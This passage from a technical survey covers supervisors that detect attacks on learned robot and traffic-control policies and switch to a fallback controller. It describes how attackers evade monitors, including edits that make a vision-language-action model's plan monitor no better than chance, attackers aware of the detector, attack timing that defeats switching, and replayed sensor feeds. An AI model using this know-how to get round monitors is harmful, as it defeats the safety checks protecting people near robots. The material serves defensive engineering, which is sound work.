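AD³ measures the difference between two probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when they match. In Pong, AD³ caught all five attacks with no false alarms. In Freeway, it caught the attack with no false alarms in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and training algorithm. It did worse in Breakout, where an attacked game often ended before AD³ had recorded enough actions.

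That last problem would be serious for a physical machine. In Pong, AD³ ignored the first 400 steps because the pattern was still unstable, and those steps take about 27 seconds at 15 decisions a second. An attack that starts late in a long run may also change the pattern slowly, because thousands of normal actions are already in the count. An attacker can also avoid detection by falsifying only a few well-chosen observations. AD³ is therefore better suited to choosing the policy for the next run than to protecting the current one.

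*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a quicker method that compares the action distributions a policy produces at nearby moments. These can differ a lot even without an attack if the surroundings change quickly, but comparing moments that are closer together reduces this problem.

Robot foundation models give a supervisor more behaviour to check. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, and some of these models write out a plan first. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested two monitors on one that does, DeepThinkVLA, in simulated handling tasks. One monitor checks whether the plan matches the instruction, mostly by comparing the objects named in each. The other measures how unusual each action is for the task.

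The plan monitor was almost perfect when the attacker only swapped the object's name in the plan, with an AUC of 0.996. When the attacker also put the correct name back somewhere in the plan, the AUC fell to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. For attacks on the camera image, the AUC was never above 0.7. A PGD attack on the image cut the model's success rate from 93 to 50 per cent. The action monitor flagged only 20 per cent of these attacked runs and 3.5 per cent of normal runs. Combining the two monitors with equal weight raised these rates to 28 and 8.5 per cent.

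Trinh and colleagues treated every flagged run as abandoned and therefore unsuccessful, so their finding that no combination of the monitors raised the success rate under this attack was inevitable. The monitors' low detection rates are a better reason to doubt them. A supervisor with a good fallback could still benefit from the runs the monitors do flag.

Comparisons between monitors can be misleading unless every monitor has the same target false-alarm rate. The combined monitor at first seemed to beat the plan monitor by 24.6 percentage points, because the plan monitor's threshold was so strict that it rejected 40 to 67 per cent of normal runs. When they gave every version the same target rate, the combined monitor did worse than the plan monitor.

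### Distance from normal data

A supervisor can also learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when new data differ too much from them. In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues apply this to the activations inside a policy's network, which the policy computes anyway. They trained a policy to drive on a simulated road, recorded its activations in normal driving, and gave 500 samples to each of eleven standard anomaly detectors. The attacks used PGD to make the car brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. For the largest attack, eight detectors had an AUC of 1.00 and the worst had about 0.90.

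In another test, a fallback that pulled over into the emergency lane at the first alarm prevented crashes. But the false-alarm rate was set at 10 per cent per observation, and each run lasted up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, 98 per cent of full-length attack-free runs would include at least one. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but the car would still pull over far too often. A car that has stopped in the emergency lane also can't crash later in the run, so crash rates favour any detector that stops the car early.

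Activations have also become a popular signal for robot foundation models. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) attached simple probes to the activations of the π0.5 model. The probes detected failing tasks about as well as or better than monitors that use a separate vision-language model, and they need much less computing power. The tests covered ordinary failures in simulation and on real robots. Attacks are harder to detect because a false image also changes the activations that the probes read.

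Another way to measure distance from normal data is to see how well a network can reconstruct an observation. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. If it has seen only normal data in training, it tends to rebuild abnormal data badly. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, use an autoencoder with memory, so that it can judge each observation o in the light of earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm when the largest error in the rebuilt observation o′ is above a threshold C:

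maxᵢ | oᵢ − o′ᵢ | > C

After an alarm, a second autoencoder, the denoiser, estimates the true observation and passes it to the standard policy. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal runs, attacked the recordings, and taught the network to recover the originals. Because they attacked only recordings, no robot had to act on false observations during training, which matters if the robot is real and expensive.

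The tests covered five simulated robots, two training algorithms and four attacks. Without an attack, the detector correctly classified at least 95 per cent of observations. Under attack, it missed fewer than 4 per cent of the falsified ones. Two of the attacks on Hopper caused more false alarms than the rest.

The HalfCheetah results are particularly interesting because it was the only robot with a good case for a supervisor in the measurements of Nakanishi and colleagues. The strongest attack reduced a standard policy's return to 1,017. With the detector and denoiser, the return was 8,174 under that attack and 8,935 without one, 9 per cent less than the undefended policy earned. The robust policy from Nakanishi and colleagues earned 3,584 under an attack with the same budget and 5,881 without one. The two studies used different training algorithms and attacks, so their returns aren't directly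 comparable, but the gap is large enough to make repairing observations worth trying before switching policies.

The main doubt is how well the method copes with an attacker who knows about it. Xiong and colleagues let the attacker target the detector, denoiser and policy together. Compared with an attacker unaware of the defence, this attacker lowered the return by at most 28 per cent, on Ant. In many cases the return was higher, once by 63 per cent. An informed attacker can always repeat the uninformed attack, so a higher return means that the search for a better attack failed. A stronger search would probably do more damage than was measured here.

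*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that makes very small changes and largely evaded two existing detectors that look for unusual inputs.

### Disagreement with a trusted sensor

A second sensor can expose a false reading that looks normal. Suppose a drone's satellite position has a standard error of 3 metres along one axis, and a ground radar measures the same position with an independent standard error of 4 metres. The difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. A false shift of 60 metres is twelve standard deviations, so a single comparison is enough to detect it. A shift of 10 metres is only two standard deviations. Differences at least that large occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so a supervisor would need CUSUM to detect the shift.

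*Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) compares each measurement with an estimate of the vehicle's state and runs a two-sided CUSUM, which adds up positive and negative errors separately.

The comparison works no matter how the attacker produced the false reading. It can catch a replayed recording or a slowly drifting position, both of which can pass the other tests. The fallback can also use the trusted sensor afterwards, which is a big advantage over detectors that only raise an alarm.

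When two sensors disagree, the designer cannot tell which one is wrong without knowing in advance which to trust. With more sensors, a kind of majority vote can identify the wrong ones. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) cites a method that reconstructs the true state when the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

The second sensor also has to stay accurate for long enough. A drone can track its own movement with accelerometers, which no radio signal can spoof, but small errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 90 metres after one minute. The accelerometers would therefore reveal a sudden 60-metre jump, but not a shift that grows to 60 metres over that minute. If the attacker can reach both sensors and keep their readings consistent, comparing them won't reveal the attack.

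### Repairing the observation instead of changing the policy

Visual foresight and the denoiser both correct the observation and keep using the standard policy. When the correction is good, the system keeps nearly all of its normal performance and needs no robust policy, but a bad correction makes the standard policy act on another false observation, which the supervisor has accepted.

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test of repair, places a repair network between roadside traffic sensors and an unchanged traffic-light controller. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data in small steps. It starts from the suspect readings and uses earlier readings and the previous signal setting to reconstruct a plausible traffic state. When some sensors are dead, it keeps the working readings and fills in the rest. It trains on data from several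 cities so that it needs few or no examples from a new one.

In simulations based on real traffic, vehicles took 6.77 per cent less time on average than with RobustLight, an earlier method that also uses diffusion. The attacks included random noise and changes designed to provoke bad decisions. When a quarter or half of the sensor data was missing, vehicles took 12.75 per cent less time on average than with RobustLight.

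Fixed-time signals are a more useful comparison for a supervisor. They follow a set timetable and ignore the sensors, so no observation attack can affect them, which makes them a natural fallback. The table shows average travel times in seconds for three of the tests in Jinan, China. The first row uses a learned controller called Advanced-CoLight, and the others use Advanced-MaxPressure, which follows a conventional rule.

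| Condition | No defence | Repaired readings | Fixed-time fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the controller's value estimates | 521 | 286 | 428 |
| Half the sensor data missing, first traffic dataset | 1,060 | 432 | 428 |
| Half the sensor data missing, second traffic dataset | 1,210 | 912 | 369 |

Repair was much better than the fallback in the first case, no better in the second and far worse in the third. With half the data missing, fixed-time signals beat repair in 6 of the 15 combinations of three controllers and five traffic datasets. Under a few attacks, repair did slightly worse than no defence. In one test in Hangzhou, it raised the average travel time from 314 to 331 seconds.

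These results do not measure detection. MDRC relies on a separate detector to flag suspect readings, but Li and colleagues applied the repair directly to attacked readings, as if detection were perfect. Their attackers could query the controller but did not target the repair network, and an attack that did might be more effective.

The evidence that repair can run in real time is stronger. Repair took about 28 milliseconds and the whole process about 38, well within the one second between decisions. The team also connected the system to real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours, and a decision was available in 99.79 per cent of cycles. In a separate test on an hour of real sensor data, the team switched off six of twelve detector channels, and the network recovered much of the missing traffic pattern.

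Repairing observations works best when the supervisor has other reliable information, such as unaffected sensors or readings from just before the attack. Repair becomes less reliable as an attack goes on and the last trustworthy reading gets older. A supervisor could therefore repair observations at first, then switch to the fallback if the alarm continues or too many sensors are suspect. None of these studies tested that combination.

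### Comparing the signals

The choice of signal depends mainly on the attack the designer expects. A second sensor, if the machine has one, is the best choice against position spoofing or replay. Curvature and reconstruction error are more useful against small, calculated changes to images or joint readings. Any of these signals can replace r in CUSUM, which makes the supervisor slower but less likely to react to a single odd reading. The table is not a ranking, because the reported rates come from different tasks and attacks.

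| Signal | What it needs | Reported performance | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual with CUSUM | A model of the system's physics | In the worked example, an alarm at step 7 | Weak or slowly growing shifts |
| Visual foresight | An accurate frame predictor | Better than three single-image detectors in five games | Fixed patterns added to every frame |
| Curvature of the policy's loss | Access to the policy's gradients | 71–99% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at 1% false alarms; 38–85% if the attacker knows the detector | Replay and plausible false positions |
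| Action sequences (AD³) | Normal runs and hundreds of steps in service | No errors in Pong; weaker in Breakout | Brief or occasional attacks |
| Unusual actions in a robot foundation model | Normal runs of each task | 20% of attacked runs at 3.5% false alarms | Most PGD attacks on the image |
| Internal activations | Normal activations from the policy | AUC of 0.90–1.00 for large attacks in a driving simulator | Replay of normal scenes |
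| Reconstruction error | Normal sequences of observations | Under 4% missed, with at least 95% accuracy when there is no attack | Changes designed to rebuild well |
| Second sensor | An independent sensor that the attacker can't reach | In the worked example, a 60-metre shift is 12 standard deviations | Shifts within the sensors' combined error |

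## Setting the alarm threshold and the rules for switching over and back

To act on a detection signal, a supervisor needs an alarm threshold and rules for handing control to the fallback and back. A stricter alarm rule causes fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, so the designer first has to work out how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When switching pays

The costs follow from the clean and attacked returns of the two policies. The clean gap is how much more the standard policy earns than the robust one when there is no attack, and a false alarm gives this up. The attacked gap is how much more the robust policy earns under attack, and a miss gives that up. If an attack is under way for a share p of the time, a supervisor earns on average

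(1 − p) · [standard clean return − α · clean gap] + p · [robust attacked return − β · attacked gap]

Here α is the share of attack-free time with the fallback in charge, and β is the share of attacked time with the standard policy in charge. Subtracting what the robust policy would earn on its own shows that the supervisor beats it when

(1 − p)(1 − α) · clean gap > pβ · attacked gap

The left side is the gain from using the standard policy when there is no attack, and the right side is the loss from using it during one. The same subtraction for the standard policy shows that the supervisor beats it when

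p(1 − β) · attacked gap > (1 − p)α · clean gap

Suppose the standard policy earns 100 without an attack and 20 under attack, while the robust policy earns 85 and 70. The robust policy therefore earns 15 less without an attack and 50 more under attack. If the false-alarm rate α is 5 per cent and the missed-attack rate β is 10 per cent, the supervisor earns more on average than the robust policy when the probability of attack p is below about 74 per cent, and more than the standard policy when p is above about 1.6 per cent.

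| Share of time under attack | Standard policy | Robust policy | Supervisor | Supervisor with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 85 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 1% | 99.2 | 84.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| 10% | 92 | 83.5 | 95.8 | 97 |
| 25% | 80 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 85 |
| 80% | 36 | 73 | 71.9 | 76 |

The supervisor helps most when the two policies would perform about equally well alone, here at a p of 23 per cent. When attacks are rare, most of its interventions are mistakes. At a p of 1 per cent, the fallback is in charge during attacks for 0.9 per cent of the total time and in the absence of attacks for 4.95 per cent, so only about 15 per cent of its time in charge coincides with an attack. Operators who see a machine slow down so often for no reason may be tempted to turn the supervisor off.

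Some value of p satisfies both conditions whenever α + β is below 1. A supervisor that used the fallback at random 30 per cent of the time would have an α of 30 per cent and a β of 70 per cent, which add up to 1. Any detector that beats guessing is therefore useful for some attack share, though the gain may be tiny.

The range also depends on the robot. On HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues measured returns that give a clean gap of 5,104 and an attacked gap of 3,635. With the same α and β, switching gives a higher expected return than either policy alone for p between about 7 and 93 per cent. The lower limit is higher than in the example because a false alarm loses more return than a miss.

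Lowering the alarm threshold reduces β and raises α. The trade is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of α removes more than this many points of β:

(1 − p) · clean gap / (p · attacked gap)

In the example, the figure is about 30 when p is 1 per cent, 2.7 when p is 10 per cent and 0.3 when p is 50 per cent. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on p, which the designer usually has to guess.

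α and β also depend on timing. If the supervisor raises one false alarm per ten minutes of normal operation and the fallback then keeps control for 30 seconds, α is 30/630, or 4.8 per cent. If detection takes three seconds, β is at least 10 per cent for a 30-second attack and at least 60 per cent for a five-second one. The formulas assume that switching does not itself reduce the return, so the returns should come from runs in which the fallback takes over partway through.

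### Why a good average does not guarantee safety

These averages treat p as given, but an attacker chooses it. Under a permanent attack, the supervisor in the example earns 65 and the robust policy 70, so a designer who cares only about the worst attack share should use the robust policy all the time.

An attacker who also chooses the timing can do even more damage. Suppose detection takes half a second and the robust policy then keeps control for ten seconds. The attacker falsifies the readings only for the first half-second after each return to the standard policy. The standard policy is then in control during every attack and the robust policy the rest of the time, so α and β are both 100 per cent. The supervisor earns about 82. Under the same attack, the robust policy alone would earn 84 and the standard policy alone 96.

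An average also lets good runs offset bad ones, although no number of good runs can undo a crash. A three-second delay in a 30-second attack gives a β of only 10 per cent, but in those three seconds two drones flying at each other, each at 20 metres per second, get 120 metres closer. The designer therefore needs a second rule that limits how far the system can drift, whatever the attacker does.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

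Simplex designs derive the switching rule from three nested sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The recoverable set is the part of the safe set from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The standard policy stays in control while the state is in the trigger set, which lies inside the recoverable set.

A small rover from Phan and colleagues shows how a state can be safe but not recoverable. The rover travels at up to 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and must stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At full speed it needs 0.2 metres to stop. If it is heading at that speed for an obstacle 0.3 metres away, it is still safe, but even if the fallback brakes immediately, it will stop only 0.1 metres from the obstacle. Al-Eryani points out that a monitor that waits until the edge of the safe set always acts too late.

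Al-Eryani's example is a mobile network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells. The state is how far each cell's load is from its target, and a deviation of 1 means overload. Uncorrected deviations grow by a factor of up to 1.08 per step in one version of the model and up to 1.48 in another. To hold a cell at the edge of overload, the fallback must be able to correct 8 per cent of the limit per step in the slower version and 48 per cent in the faster one. It also needs more control authority than the standard policy to undo that policy's actions.

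Any delay between the start of trouble and the fallback's first action shrinks the trigger set. If deviations grow by a factor g per step and the delay is d steps, a deviation at the trigger radius τ becomes τ·gᵈ before the fallback acts. This must not exceed the recoverable radius r, so

τ ≤ r / gᵈ

| Delay | Trigger radius at growth of 1.08 per step | Trigger radius at growth of 1.48 per step |
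|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.93 r | 0.68 r |
| 2 steps | 0.86 r | 0.46 r |
| 5 steps | 0.68 r | 0.14 r |
| 10 steps | 0.46 r | 0.02 r |

The table leaves out disturbances and the standard policy's own actions, both of which can push the state in the wrong direction during the delay. If together they add 2 per cent of r per step, the figures for a five-step delay fall from 0.68 to 0.60 for the slower system and from 0.14 to 0.10 for the faster one. With the same addition and a nine-step delay, the faster system has no trigger set, so the standard policy could never be used.

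The delay includes the time the detector takes to collect evidence. A method that estimates the state from the last L readings may give the state as it was L − 1 steps ago. In one simulated attack on the faster system, Al-Eryani's monitor corrected for this lag and kept the largest deviation at 0.58 times the overload limit. Without the correction, the same monitor switched to the fallback two steps after the system had left the safe set, and the deviation reached 18.5 times the limit.

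Measurement noise reduces the same margin. Suppose the estimated deviation can be wrong by 0.05 r in either direction, and the designer wants no false alarms while the true deviation is below 0.60 r. The alarm threshold must then be 0.65 r, so the true deviation may reach 0.70 r before the alarm triggers. With a five-step delay, an alarm at 0.70 r is too late for the slower system.

A supervisor can make up some lost time by predicting the state a few steps ahead and switching if the prediction falls outside the recoverable set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. They injected faults into the robot's controller and varied the look-ahead. The table adds up their results on the real robot for two fallback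 controllers, used separately and together, on three circular tracks.

| Look-ahead | Interventions by the fallback | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

In a simulation that used the same equations as the recoverable set calculation, one step of look-ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The real robot needed fifteen, because its wheels slip and its motors respond late. A recoverable set from a simplified model can be dangerously optimistic, so the designer has to test the margin on the real machine. A longer look-ahead also makes the supervisor switch earlier, which tends to raise α.

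All three violations at ten steps happened when the two fallbacks were used together. The slow fallback, which has a large recoverable set, was supposed to take over first and then hand control to the faster one, but in these cases the supervisor switched directly to the faster one. Used alone, neither fallback had any violations at ten steps in a combined 86 interventions.

The faults in these tests affected the controller, not the position data. Under an observation attack, the prediction would start from a false position, so the deviation check needs readings that the attacker can't control. (Al-Eryani proved how many corrupted readings such a check can tolerate.)

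### Requiring the alarm to persist

A designer can filter out isolated false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. At 15 observations a second and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a single false alarm occurs about every seven seconds, but three in a row occur only about once in 19 hours if false alarms are independent. Clustering shortens that interval, so the designer should measure the actual one.

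Requiring consecutive alarms lengthens the delay before switching, especially with a weak detector. A detector that flags 85 per cent of falsified observations needs about four readings, on average, to produce three alarms in a row, while one that flags 38 per cent needs about 28. These were the best and worst rates for Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature detector against an informed attacker. With a looser rule of two alarms within any three readings, the weaker detector needs only about seven readings, but false alarms then come about every six minutes.

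The faster deviations grow, the less persistence the system can allow. Two extra steps of delay shrink the trigger radius by 14 per cent when deviations grow by a factor of 1.08 per step, and by 54 per cent when they grow by a factor of 1.48.

In one run by Jäger and colleagues, the fallback took over by mistake for a single 50-millisecond step because the navigation software had redrawn the robot's path and the path's apparent curvature jumped. A rule requiring two alarms in a row would have prevented this. They also had to choose how many points of the path to use to estimate its curvature. Using few points made the estimate sensitive to noise and caused false alarms, while using many could underestimate sharp bends.

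Requiring an alarm to persist before switching suits the detection signal, which shows only that an attack is likely. It is a poor fit for the deviation check, because if the prediction already lies outside the recoverable set, switching even one step later may be too late.

### Returning control to the standard policy

Phan and colleagues say that only a person could reverse the handover in the original Simplex designs. Such a handover is safe, but after one false alarm the machine loses its normal performance for the rest of the run. Switching back automatically avoids this loss, provided that noise near the threshold doesn't make the supervisor switch back and forth.

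The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for returning to the standard controller than for leaving it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a motor-driven pendulum that a neural network keeps upright. The pendulum's instability index is 0 when it is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. A simple controller takes over when the index exceeds 1, and the network regains control when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the return boundary is about a third as far from balance as the switching boundary.

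Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, has two ways to decide when to return control. Their rover uses a distance margin. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This distance covers braking, the required clearance and a small allowance for blind spots between sensors. Control returns at 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the furthest the rover can travel in five steps, so the supervisor will not have to switch again immediately.

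For an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes, Phan and colleagues instead used a simulation to decide when to switch back. The fallback turns the insulin pump off, because nothing can remove insulin that the pump has already delivered. The supervisor then simulates the patient under the neural controller, and returns control to it if the simulation shows no need to switch to the fallback again for ten time units. They found that neither the length of the simulation nor the size of the distance margin made much difference in their experiments.

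Jäger and colleagues similarly saw no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed when they varied the return threshold between 80 and 100 per cent of its maximum. Their return region was already well inside the switching boundary, so the extra margin added little. Having a clear gap seems to matter more than its exact width.

These return rules test only whether the system is in a good state. That isn't enough after an observation attack, because the fallback may have brought the system back to normal while the readings are still false. The supervisor should also wait until the detection signal has stayed low for some time. Some detection signals depend on how the standard policy responds to the readings, so that policy has to keep running in the background without controlling anything.

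Neural Simplex uses this background running to retrain the neural controller. While the fallback is in control, the neural controller proposes actions, and training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. In tests on the rover, the controller made a proposal that required a switch in 100 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in 8 of 1,000 afterwards. Retraining after an observation attack would be a mistake, because the standard policy was not at fault and the new training data would include the attacker's false readings.

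### How switching can cause instability

Frequent switching can be dangerous even between two good controllers. In *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*, Paxman and Vinnicombe give an example equivalent to a weight on a spring with slight friction. A controller pulls the weight towards the centre with a force proportional to its distance. The total stiffness is 3 with a gain of 2, and 5 with a gain of 4. The swings die away if the gain stays at either value.

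Now suppose a supervisor alternates between the two gains as follows:

1. When the weight is furthest from the centre, switch to the higher gain. The stiffer spring accelerates the weight more on its way back.
2. When the weight is moving fastest, near the centre, switch to the lower gain. The softer spring takes longer to stop the weight, so it travels further than before.

Each half-swing takes about 1.6 seconds and ends about 10 per cent further out than the last, so the motion doubles in size roughly every 12 seconds. A supervisor with no memory could produce this pattern by accident if its thresholds happened to lie at these points, and an attacker who can trigger alarms could produce it on purpose. (Averaging the actions of two stable controllers can also destabilise a system.)

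A minimum stay, which control engineers call a dwell time, prevents the problem by giving friction time to remove energy. In this example, one cycle of switching up and back can increase the energy of the motion by at most about 67 per cent, if the energy measure allows for friction. Friction removes at least that increase in 2.6 seconds, so a minimum stay of 1.3 seconds with each gain guarantees that the swings die away, whatever the timing of the switches.

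With a minimum stay, the controller in charge may start to perform unacceptably before the next switch is allowed (Hespanha et al., 2003). This rules out any minimum stay for the standard policy, because the fallback must be able to take over at once. The supervisor can instead apply the whole delay to the fallback. In the spring example, a minimum stay of 2.6 seconds in the fallback is enough on its own.

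The rule can also be looser than a fixed stay. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching between stable linear systems is stable if it is slow enough on average. They require that the number of switches N in any period of length t satisfies

N ≤ N₀ + t / τ_D

Here τ_D is the average time between switches, and N₀ allows the supervisor to switch several times in quick succession when it has to, as long as it switches less often later.

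Hysteresis can enforce such an average. In Hespanha and Morse's design, each of m candidate controllers has a score based on its model's forecast errors, with the weight on older errors fading at a rate set by λ. The supervisor changes controller only when the current one's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. The average time between switches is then at least log(1 + h) / (2λm), apart from the initial allowance. With two controllers, h = 0.5 and λ = 0.05 per second, the bound is about two seconds.

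The minimum stay should also be longer than the control loop's delay, or the supervisor may decide again before the readings reflect its last decision. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes a mobile network in which an arbiter chooses between the commands of several AI agents. The agents act every five seconds, and measurement and delivery bring the total delay to about seven seconds. The minimum stay is eight seconds, and the test software will not start a run if the minimum stay is set below the estimated delay. Any supervisor could use the same start-up check.

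Another lower limit comes from the time it takes to judge a controller. In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) try out candidate controllers for fixed periods on an unknown linear system and calculate how long each trial must be to expose a controller that makes the system unstable. The main term in that length is proportional to 1/log g, where g is the growth per step, so a trial has to be about five times as long at a growth of 1.08 as at 1.48, although slower growth also leaves more time to react. Their method keeps a bad controller running until its trial ends, so it is better suited to finding a controller than to protecting a drone in flight.

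### The complete supervisor

The following pseudocode combines these rules. The detection signal is z, and "deviation" is the largest distance from normal operation that the supervisor predicts over the next h steps if the standard policy is in control. The prediction starts from trusted sensor readings. Initially, the standard policy is in control and all counters are zero.

```
at every control step:
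    z         <- detection signal from the latest readings
    deviation <- largest predicted deviation over the next h steps

    if z > alarm_level:  alarms <- alarms + 1   else: alarms <- 0
    if z < clear_level:  clears <- clears + 1   else: clears <- 0

    if the standard policy is in charge:
        if alarms >= k_alarm or deviation > trigger_radius:
            put the fallback in charge
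            stay <- 0;  clears <- 0
            takeovers <- takeovers + 1

    else:
        stay <- stay + 1
        if stay >= min_stay
           and clears >= k_clear
           and deviation < return_radius
           and takeovers < max_takeovers:
               put the standard policy in charge
               alarms <- 0

    apply the action of the policy in charge
```

The clear level must be below the alarm level, and the return radius below the trigger radius. The limit on takeovers guards against an attacker who strikes briefly each time the standard policy returns. Once the supervisor reaches the limit, the fallback stays in control until a person has checked the system and reset the counter, as in the original Simplex designs.

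| If the designer raises | False-alarm share α | Miss share β | Delay before the fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm_level | Falls | Rises | Longer |
| k_alarm | Falls | Rises | At least one step longer per extra alarm |
| trigger_radius | Falls | Rises | Longer |
| h (look-ahead) | Rises | Falls | Shorter |
| clear_level | Falls | Rises if the attack continues at a low level | No change |
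| k_clear | Rises | Falls if the attack pauses and resumes | No change |
| return_radius | Falls | May rise | No change |
| min_stay | Rises | Falls if the attack pauses and resumes | No change |
| max_takeovers | Falls | Rises under repeated short attacks | No change |

It makes sense to set the safety parameters before the economic ones. The designer measures how fast deviations grow on the real machine, then chooses the trigger radius and look-ahead so that the fallback can still recover after the longest expected delay. This limits how large k_alarm can be. The designer then uses the break-even formulas to choose the alarm level within that limit, with α and β measured on recorded runs. If no setting meets both the safety limit and an acceptable α, the designer needs a faster detector or a stronger fallback.

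## A worked case: a robot arm that stops when its camera feed is replayed

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete supervisor for one robot and one attack. A simulated UR5 robot arm has to reach a target while avoiding a human arm moving nearby. Its standard policy is a neural network that reads a colour-and-depth camera image, the robot's joint positions and velocities, and the positions of the robot's tip and the target. Thirty times a second, the policy outputs a movement command with three components, each between −1 and 1.

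Two seconds into a run, the attacker replaces the camera feed with a recording of another run. The two runs start from matching states, so the recording suits the scene. The robot then steers around the place where the recording shows a person's arm, but the arm is no longer there.

### Why a replay looks normal

The best-known replay attack is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then played them in a loop to the alarm software and the control room while it damaged the centrifuges.

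Detectors that look for unusual readings miss a replay, and detectors that forecast the next reading often miss it too. The controller reacts to the recording, so it issues roughly the same commands as in the recorded run. A forecast made from those commands and the replayed readings therefore matches the next replayed reading.

Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the exact condition for a linear system with a Kalman filter. It depends on the matrix

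(A + BL)(I − KC)

A describes how the state evolves, B the effect of commands and C what the sensors measure, while L and K are the gains of the controller and the filter. If repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks every error to zero, the chi-square test's detection rate during a replay falls to its false-alarm rate, so its alarms are no evidence of a replay. If some errors grow instead, the detection rate rises to 100 per cent. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues showed in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) that forecast errors alone can also miss replays in nonlinear systems.

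### A secret signal in the commands

To detect replayed readings, Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009 that the controller add a small random signal to its commands and check that the sensor readings respond to it. A recording contains the response to old random values, so it doesn't match the current signal. Researchers later named the method physical watermarking, after the hidden marks that identify the owner of an image or film.

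In the robot-arm study, the command that reaches the robot is the policy's command plus a random signal φ, drawn afresh at every step from a normal distribution with mean zero. The detector knows φ and includes its effect in the forecast. During a replay, the forecast error is approximately

r = r′ + G(φ′ − φ)

Here r′ is the ordinary forecast error, φ′ is the random signal in the recorded run, and G measures how strongly the signal affects what the camera shows. The replayed image lacks the response to φ and contains an unexpected response to φ′, so both signals add to the error.

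Suppose the ordinary error has a variance of 1, as does each signal's effect. The replay raises the error's variance from 1 to 3. A single error is weak evidence of a replay, because a value of 1.7 is typical during one and fairly common otherwise. But without a replay, the average squared error over 20 independent readings has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average of 3 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

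### From camera images to a stop

Each image contains 76,800 numbers, which would be difficult to forecast, so Parameshwaran and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that condenses each image into 64 numbers. A second network predicts how these 64 numbers will change, given the commands the robot actually received. They trained both networks only on attack-free runs.

The detector predicts the encoder's output for the next four images, waits for those images, and subtracts the prediction from the actual output. This gives a residual of 256 numbers for each 0.13-second window. The detector then standardises the residual using its mean and covariance in normal operation, so that each number should have mean 0 and variance 1 when there is no attack.

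A multivariate CUSUM score applies the running sum of the basic CUSUM test to the whole vector. If ε is the latest standardised residual and s the previous sum, the update is

d = s + ε

new s = (1 − q/‖d‖) · d, or zero if ‖d‖ ≤ q

The score is the length of s, and the constant q reduces the influence of old evidence. Here q is 0.5, which is very small for a vector of 256 numbers, whose normal length is about 16. If the residuals are independent, the score keeps rising for many windows in normal operation, and the alarm threshold has to allow for that.

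The decision to stop depends on a separate number, the attack belief c. This is the estimated probability that the run contains a replay, and Bayes' rule updates it after each window:

new c = c·κ₁ / (c·κ₁ + (1 − c)·κ₀)

Here κ₀ is the likelihood of the latest residual in a normal run, and κ₁ is its likelihood in an attacked run, allowing for the chance that the attack has not started yet. The belief starts at 1 per cent, and in the formula an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting in each window. The belief rises above 0.9 in nine windows, or 1.2 seconds, only if each residual is roughly four or five times as likely under a replay as in normal operation.

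The belief depends only on the individual residuals, because the running sum cancels out of both likelihoods. The CUSUM score therefore does not affect the stop, although the paper describes the belief as based on the CUSUM evidence.

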